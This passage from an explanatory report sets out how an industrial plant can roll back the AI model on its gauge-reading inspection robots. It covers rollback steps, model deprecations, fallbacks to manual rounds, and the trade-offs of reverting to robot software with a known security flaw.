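The plant needs the following steps in writing before the first robot changes version:

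1. Keep the old version runnable. Each night, software sends it a few stored photographs and checks its identifier and answers.
2. Store everything that belongs with the old version as one package, including its instructions, image preparation, limits with their units, and the code that reads its answers.
3. Let the shift supervisor order the return at any hour, and name a deputy. The operations manager has already accepted the old version, so nobody needs to approve it again.
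4. Start manual readings of the most dangerous gauges as soon as the order is given, without waiting to see how long the switch takes.
5. Restore the whole package on every affected robot.
6. Check that it worked. Each robot returns the right identifier, reads the fixed photographs correctly and gets one out-of-limit report through to the control room.
7. Run the old version on the photographs that the new version has already read, starting with the latest ones from the most dangerous gauges.
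8. Keep the new version's answers and logs for the investigation, and tell the builder and supplier what happened.

The package matters because settings often don't carry over between model versions. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that the move from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash added a control for how much the model reasons and removed some other controls. If the plant restored an old model but kept the new settings, requests might fail, or the model might behave differently than it did in testing.

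Rereading the photographs in step 7 can uncover a dangerous miss. After two weeks with one robot, there are 13,440 photographs to reread, a little more than the whole fleet takes in a day.

A model that runs on the robot or the plant's own server can be rolled back more automatically. Baggiani and Köhl (2026), in *Industrial IoT Security*, recommend redundant storage, watchdogs, signed releases and automated rollback for industrial devices. Redundant storage lets the device keep the old software while it installs the new version. A watchdog is a timer that restarts the device if the software stops responding. It will catch a crash, but a model that mistakes bar for psi keeps responding on time, so the plant still needs someone who can order a rollback.

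The inspection robots have a simple safe state, because a robot that stops on a clear walkway harms nobody. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) warns in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping other machines partway through an action can create a new risk. For instance, an arm that has lifted a drum of solvent should set it down before the old version takes over. Gill-Lakhowal recommends approving such stopping procedures in advance, then testing whether the machine follows them when its permission to act is withdrawn at random moments. The test should record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors. An emergency stop must still work immediately, whatever the planned procedure.

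The integrator should rehearse going back to the previous version on the first robot before release, and time every step. Each gauge gets at most one more reading from the faulty version if the switch and checks take an hour, and four if they take 24 hours, as OpenAI's rollback did. Later rehearsals should include a night shift when the supervisor is away, because the plan has to work even when the integrator's best engineer isn't on site.

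### What a return can't undo

Luo and colleagues point out that rolling back a robot's software doesn't repair an object the robot has damaged. Likewise, going back to the old model doesn't repair a compressor that ran without seal oil because the control room got no report. After the rollback, someone should run the old version on the stored photographs and inspect the equipment behind any dangerous miss by the update that it finds.

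Wrong readings also remain in the plant's records. If maintenance software used them to postpone a pump overhaul, the overhaul stays postponed until someone reverses the decision. Engineers should mark the affected readings as unreliable and add corrected values beside them instead of overwriting them, because an investigator will need to see what the control room operators saw at the time. Engineers should then trace which decisions were based on the readings and which other systems used them.

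Staff habits take longer to reverse than the software. After two weeks of false alarms from the new version, technicians may ignore the old version's reports too. They will also have adapted to the new version's mistakes, so they need a briefing on the old version's mistakes before it goes back into use.

### When the old version has gone

A contract can set the earliest date on which the supplier may retire a model, but many customers won't have that protection. Google tells users of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 to move to ER 2 by changing the model name in their requests. Changing it back stopped working on 31 August, before the plant could have finished its 35-day test programme.

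The plant would need the old version for 84 days in total, including three weeks of staged release and four weeks of watching the whole fleet. Even 90 days' notice would leave little time for a second attempt if the update failed.

A retired version can also seem available when it isn't. In June, Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed 16 October as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro and recommended a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro as its replacement. Requests for 2.5 Pro now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A plant that tried to return to 2.5 Pro today could receive readings from a model it had never accepted, even if it had tested the recommended replacement during the summer. This is another reason to check the old version every night.

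If no old version is left, the plant has three alternatives:

- **Another accepted model.** The builder can run a second model through the same tests in advance, ideally an open model on its own server, which no supplier can retire. The second model needs its own acceptance record and fresh tests whenever the gauges or cameras change.
- **Conventional automation.** An electronic pressure or level sensor wired to the control room doesn't need a model at all. Fitting one to every gauge may cost too much, but it makes sense where a missed report would be most dangerous.
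- **Manual rounds.** At two minutes per gauge, one person needs eight hours to read the 240 gauges on a robot's round. Staff can't match the robot's four rounds a day, but they could read the 20 most dangerous gauges in 40 minutes.

CISA and its partners want any process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual work. The plant has to maintain that ability even while the robots are working well. It should keep enough trained people on staff and have them do some rounds, particularly where robots took over because the walk is unpleasant or dangerous.

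### Going back to a version with a security flaw

Sometimes the old version still works but has a known weakness. In 2026, researchers reported a flaw in PolyScope 5, the software that runs Universal Robots' arms. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* reports a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. An attacker who can reach one of the robot's network services can run commands on its controller without a password. The flaw affects every version before 5.25.1, which fixed it.

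If an integrator installs the fixed version and the arm no longer works properly with the site's model, going back to the old version would restore compatibility but also bring back the flaw. The attack works only if the service is switched on and reachable, so the integrator could switch the service off or block access to it from the rest of the network. At the time of the report, CISA knew of no public attacks using the flaw, but attackers can study a published fix to learn how to exploit machines that don't have it.

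The plant has to base its decision on what an attacker could reach and what would still protect people if the attack succeeded. It can't compare the two dangers by counting failures in tests, because a model that misreads a dial does so at a measurable rate, whereas an attacker may do nothing for a year and then attack every robot in one night.

Briefly going back to the earlier version may be reasonable if the integrator has blocked the attacker's route in, the hardwired trip and laser scanners don't depend on the vulnerable software, and the acceptance record sets an end date. If an attacker could use a single compromised office computer to take control of an arm that people work beside, the arm should stay off until both faults have a fix. The plant can be more cautious with the gauge-reading robots than with most machines, because it can park them and send staff to read the dials.
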